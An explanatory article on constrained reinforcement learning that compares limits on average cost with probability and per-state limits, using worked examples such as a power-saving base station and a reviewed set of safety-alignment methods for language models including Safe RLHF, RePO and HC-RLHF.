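The theorem holds for any task policy, even an untrained one, if the dynamics are known and deterministic, the projection enforces its constraints exactly, and every run starts in a state from which the backup policy can return. In one test, a simulated drone had to follow a vertical loop that rose half a metre above a 3-metre ceiling. PS2-RL kept the drone below the ceiling in all 10,000 test episodes, while CPO did so in 70.0 per cent and SAC with a Lagrange multiplier in 58.6 per cent. In a lane-keeping task, the figures were 100 per cent for PS2-RL, 64.2 per cent for CPO and 30.0 per cent for SAC with the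 multiplier.

When Yun and colleagues removed the projection layer after training, no drone episode was safe. When they added it only after training, every episode was safe, but the drone followed the loop 41 to 45 per cent less accurately. They have not tested the method on hardware, and they leave to future work both uncertain dynamics and constraints based on camera images or other sensor data.

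## When is a limit on average cost the right requirement?

A limit on average cost is the right requirement when a low cost on one occasion makes up for a high cost on another. Energy, wear, delay and service levels often work this way. Harm to people usually doesn't, but a well-known method for training language models also limits its average.

Suppose the cost of 10 on the delivery vehicle's route B is tyre wear. A fleet owner pays for all the tyres and has no reason to care which trips wore them out. Over 10,000 trips, the best policy causes a total wear of about 25,000, with a standard deviation of only 433, so the owner will pay very close to the expected cost. A limit of 2.5 on every trip would rule out route B and cut the average reward by a fifth, even though the owner had budgeted for the wear.

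Average limits are also practical because the agent needs only recorded costs, not a model of its environment. Wachi and colleagues add that the theory is well studied and that several algorithms have guarantees of optimality or safety. They say that directly limiting the probability of any violation in a run is much harder, so most work on it relies on approximations or on assumptions such as known linear dynamics.

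A budget is also easier to state than a penalty weight, because it has the same units as the cost. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) makes a similar point about Seldonian algorithms, which let a user set a limit directly, such as at most a 5 per cent probability of harm. That is a limit on probability, so this advantage isn't unique to limits on average cost.

### A base station that saves power

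Suppose a mobile-phone base station receives 800 data packets a second. On low power it uses 500 watts and can send 900 packets a second, and on high power it uses 800 watts and can send 1,000. In the simplest standard queue model, with random arrivals and random sending times, the average delay in seconds is 1 divided by the difference between the sending rate and the arrival rate, which gives 10 milliseconds on low power and 5 on high power.

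The operator has promised an average delay of at most 8 milliseconds. If the station spends a share q of its time on high power, in periods long enough for the changeovers not to matter, it needs

10 − 5q ≤ 8,

so q = 0.4 and the average power is 620 watts. If every period had to meet the limit, the station would have to stay on high power and use 800 watts. The Lagrange multiplier is 300/5 = 60 watts per millisecond, which tells the operator what a stricter promise would cost: an average of 7 milliseconds would take 680 watts. A learning agent could find the same policy by measuring delay and power, without knowing the queue formula.

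A limit on the average suits someone downloading a file, who cares only about when the whole file arrives. It is less suitable for a video call in which packets are useless after 30 milliseconds. In this model, 5 per cent of packets miss that deadline on low power and 0.25 per cent on high power, so about 3.1 per cent are late under the 620-watt policy. To reduce this to 1 per cent, the station would have to spend 84 per cent of its time on high power and use 752 watts. Even then, a customer who called only during low-power periods would lose 5 per cent. Neither setting can guarantee that every packet arrives in time.

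### The same limit for language models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a language model's responses to prompts, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write responses with high predicted rewards. Using a single reward for both helpfulness and harmlessness makes it hard to control the balance between them, because a refusal can be harmless but useless.

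*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) therefore separated helpfulness from harmlessness. Annotators marked each response as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm, and separately ranked responses for helpfulness and for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model, while the harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a cost model, which classifies a response as harmful if its cost is above zero. The logistic function turns the cost into a probability, so a cost of 2 corresponds to an 88 per cent chance that an annotator would mark the response as unsafe, and a cost of −2 to a 12 per cent chance.

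Dai and colleagues wanted every response to every prompt to have a cost of at most zero. They considered this too difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they instead limited the expected cost over prompts and responses, using a Lagrange multiplier to enforce the limit. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) also uses the average, on the grounds that it is hard to keep the cost of every possible response below zero with neural networks.

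Some of the usual problems with average limits matter less here. Each response receives a single cost for the whole response, so delaying harm doesn't lower a policy's measured cost. However, each prompt acts as a starting state and the limit averages over all prompts, so the expected cost can still exceed the limit on some of them.

The 2023 experiments put Alpaca-7B, a small early model, through three rounds of training. The share of responses to the evaluation prompts that annotators considered harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent, and human ratings of helpfulness rose. The researchers also tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one objective at the expense of the other, and moderate weights did worse than the multiplier. The multiplier wasn't the only cause of the fall in harmful responses, because each round also used new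 preference data, and from the second round the researchers added prompts that had provoked harmful responses.

### How harmless answers offset harmful ones

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two prompts. The response to one has a cost of −10 and the response to the other has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero even though one of the two responses is harmful. The paper calls this "safety compensation". The same cancellation let the speeding car meet its budget. It can happen here because the cost model gives negative scores to harmless responses.

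In one training experiment, the model's average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with the average limit did not make the model any safer, because it already satisfied the constraint.

Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces the cost C with max(0, C) before averaging. In the example, the two values become 0 and 5, so the average is 2.5 and the harmless response no longer helps. The policy maximises

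reward − λ × max(0, C),

where λ grows whenever a batch contains a harmful response and never falls. In practice, RePO trains on harmless responses for helpfulness alone. For harmful ones, it weights reward by 1/(1 + λ) and cost by λ/(1 + λ), so at λ = 4 the cost counts for 80 per cent.

Peng and colleagues prove that the ideal version is equivalent to a limit on every response. This is the earlier trick of setting a zero budget for a cost that can't be negative, and it has the same weakness, since the right λ may be infinite. The actual algorithm caps λ, so it may allow some harmful responses in exchange for more reward.

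The table gives the share of responses rated safe by each of two judges, GPT-4 and the learned cost model that RePO also used in training.

| Starting model and judge | Before | Safe RLHF | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, cost model | 44.0% | 90.6% | 96.1% |
| Alpaca-7B, GPT-4 | 23.7% | 51.2% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, cost model | 41.6% | 76.7% | 91.5% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, GPT-4 | 22.0% | 45.9% | 68.6% |

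On Alpaca-7B, the models trained with Safe RLHF and RePO had similar average costs (−12.50 and −13.85), but the cost model classified less than half as many of RePO's responses as unsafe. The cost model and GPT-4 both rated RePO better, but their estimates of how safe it was differed widely, partly because GPT-4 evaluated responses to a largely different set of prompts. Even so, the cost model supplied the training signal, so its score of 96 per cent is weak evidence that 96 per cent of responses are safe.

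### Confidence in the average

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) keeps the limit on the average but requires statistical evidence that the model meets it. Its method, HC-RLHF, trains a candidate model under a stricter limit, then tests it on prompts not used in training. The method releases the candidate only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost is within the original limit, and otherwise returns no model.

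Suppose 100 test responses have an average cost of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 5. At 90 per cent confidence, the upper bound on expected cost is −0.5 + 1.29 × 5/√100 = 0.15, so the candidate fails a limit of zero. With 400 responses and the same average and standard deviation, the bound is −0.18 and the candidate passes.

In 30 trials at this confidence level, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the limit. A method with a true failure rate of 10 per cent would have no failures in 30 trials only about 4 per cent of the time. On 100 unseen prompts, GPT-4 rated the HC-RLHF model less harmful than the Safe RLHF model in 46 cases and more harmful in 29.

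The guarantee applies to the average score from the learned cost model, so harmless responses can still offset harmful ones, and an error in the cost model carries over into the guarantee. It holds only if users send the same mix of prompts as in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection.

### Limits on the whole distribution or on each prompt

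*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents RAD, a method that compares the new model's costs with a reference model's at every level, from the safest responses to the most harmful. RAD adds up the improvements and requires the total to reach a threshold, which was 10 in the experiments.

The constraint ignores levels at which the new model is worse than the reference model. If half of the reference model's responses cost −5 and half cost 5, a new model with costs of −30 and 8 passes with an average improvement of 12.5, even though its harmful responses have become more harmful. Giving weight only to the most harmful responses, as CVaR does, would prevent this. In the experiments, the cost model rated 97 per cent of responses safe with CVaR weights, 93 per cent for Safe RLHF and 92 per cent for RAD with equal weights. The advantage of CVaR weights was much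 smaller on HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests. GPT-4o-mini preferred the CVaR version to Safe RLHF in 28.6 per cent of cases, preferred Safe RLHF in 24.9 per cent and called the rest ties.

Two methods from 2026 do not use a cost model in training. Both use supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example responses, instead of reinforcement learning. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) gives each training prompt its own multiplier. It requires the probability of a refusal to be above one threshold for every unsafe prompt and below another for every safe prompt. With this method, 96 per cent of responses were harmless, compared with 53 and 78 per cent for two settings of an average limit. The stricter average setting also moved the model much further from the helpful model it was meant to resemble. The 96 per cent figure again comes from a learned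 cost model, used here only to judge the responses. A new prompt has no multiplier, so safety on unseen prompts depends on how well the model generalises.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, address models that become less safe during later fine-tuning. They measure how far the log-probability of each response in a set of safe examples has fallen, and allow a fall of more than 0.1 (about a 10 per cent drop in probability) for at most 5 per cent of examples. Counting such examples gives no usable gradient, so they replace the count with a ramp, which with their settings equals 10 times the fall, or zero if the probability rose. The constraint is therefore a limit of 0.005 on the average fall, with rises counted as zero, which implies the 5 per cent limit by Markov's inequality.

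The tests used fine-tuning data that was half harmful. With a Qwen model of 4 billion parameters and a sentiment task, the share of harmful responses was 35 per cent before fine-tuning, 54.6 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning and 34 per cent after fine-tuning with the constraint. On a mathematics task, the constraint reduced accuracy from 63 to 27 per cent. The constraint only preserves the safety that a model already has. A Llama model gave harmful responses to 79 per cent of the test prompts before fine-tuning and 78 to 79 per cent afterwards. A learned classifier was again used to identify harmful responses.

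Errors in the scores also matter more when limits apply to individual responses. Suppose a response has a true cost of −1 and the cost model's error averages zero with a standard deviation of 2. Over many such responses the average score is still −1, so an average limit is unaffected. But the average of max(0, score) is 0.4, so RePO would penalise harmless responses. In the tests by Dai and colleagues, the cost model trained on data from all three rounds classified about 86 per cent of responses correctly. Hounie and colleagues allow for outliers by letting the limit loosen for individual prompts, with a penalty for doing so, though in their safety test this lowered the share of harmless responses to between 60 and 77 per cent.

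### Which limit suits which task?

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) concludes that no stricter alternative to an average limit is best for every task. Probability limits need credible probabilities, CVaR needs good estimates of rare high costs, and methods that keep the system within a safe set can take too much computation.

A limit on average cost is suitable when a low cost in one case can offset a high cost in another. Usually this means that the same person or organisation bears all the costs, each cost is small, and the system can keep operating afterwards. The mix of situations must also be stable. If a language model fails on 1 per cent of the prompts in its test, a user who sends only prompts of that kind will see it fail every time. Harmful responses meet neither condition, because a harmless answer to one person doesn't help another who is injured by a harmful one, and the people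 most likely to cause harm choose their own prompts.

A probability limit is more suitable when each violation matters but the operator can tolerate a few. The operator has to say what the probability refers to, such as a packet, a call or a year of operation. The operator must also be able to collect enough data to check the limit, and smaller probabilities take more trials to check.

If a single violation would be irreversible, the limit should hold in every state. Enforcing it requires more information than sampled costs provide, such as a known formula for the constraint. No such formula exists for harmful text, so training can aim to keep every response within the limit but can't guarantee it.

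One system may need several kinds of limit. Bloor and colleagues formulate process control with an expected total of energy use and deviations from a target, a probability limit on the state at each step, and limits on the controls that always apply. The base station could have a limit on average delay for downloads, a 1 per cent limit on late packets for calls, and a temperature limit for its amplifier that must hold at every moment.
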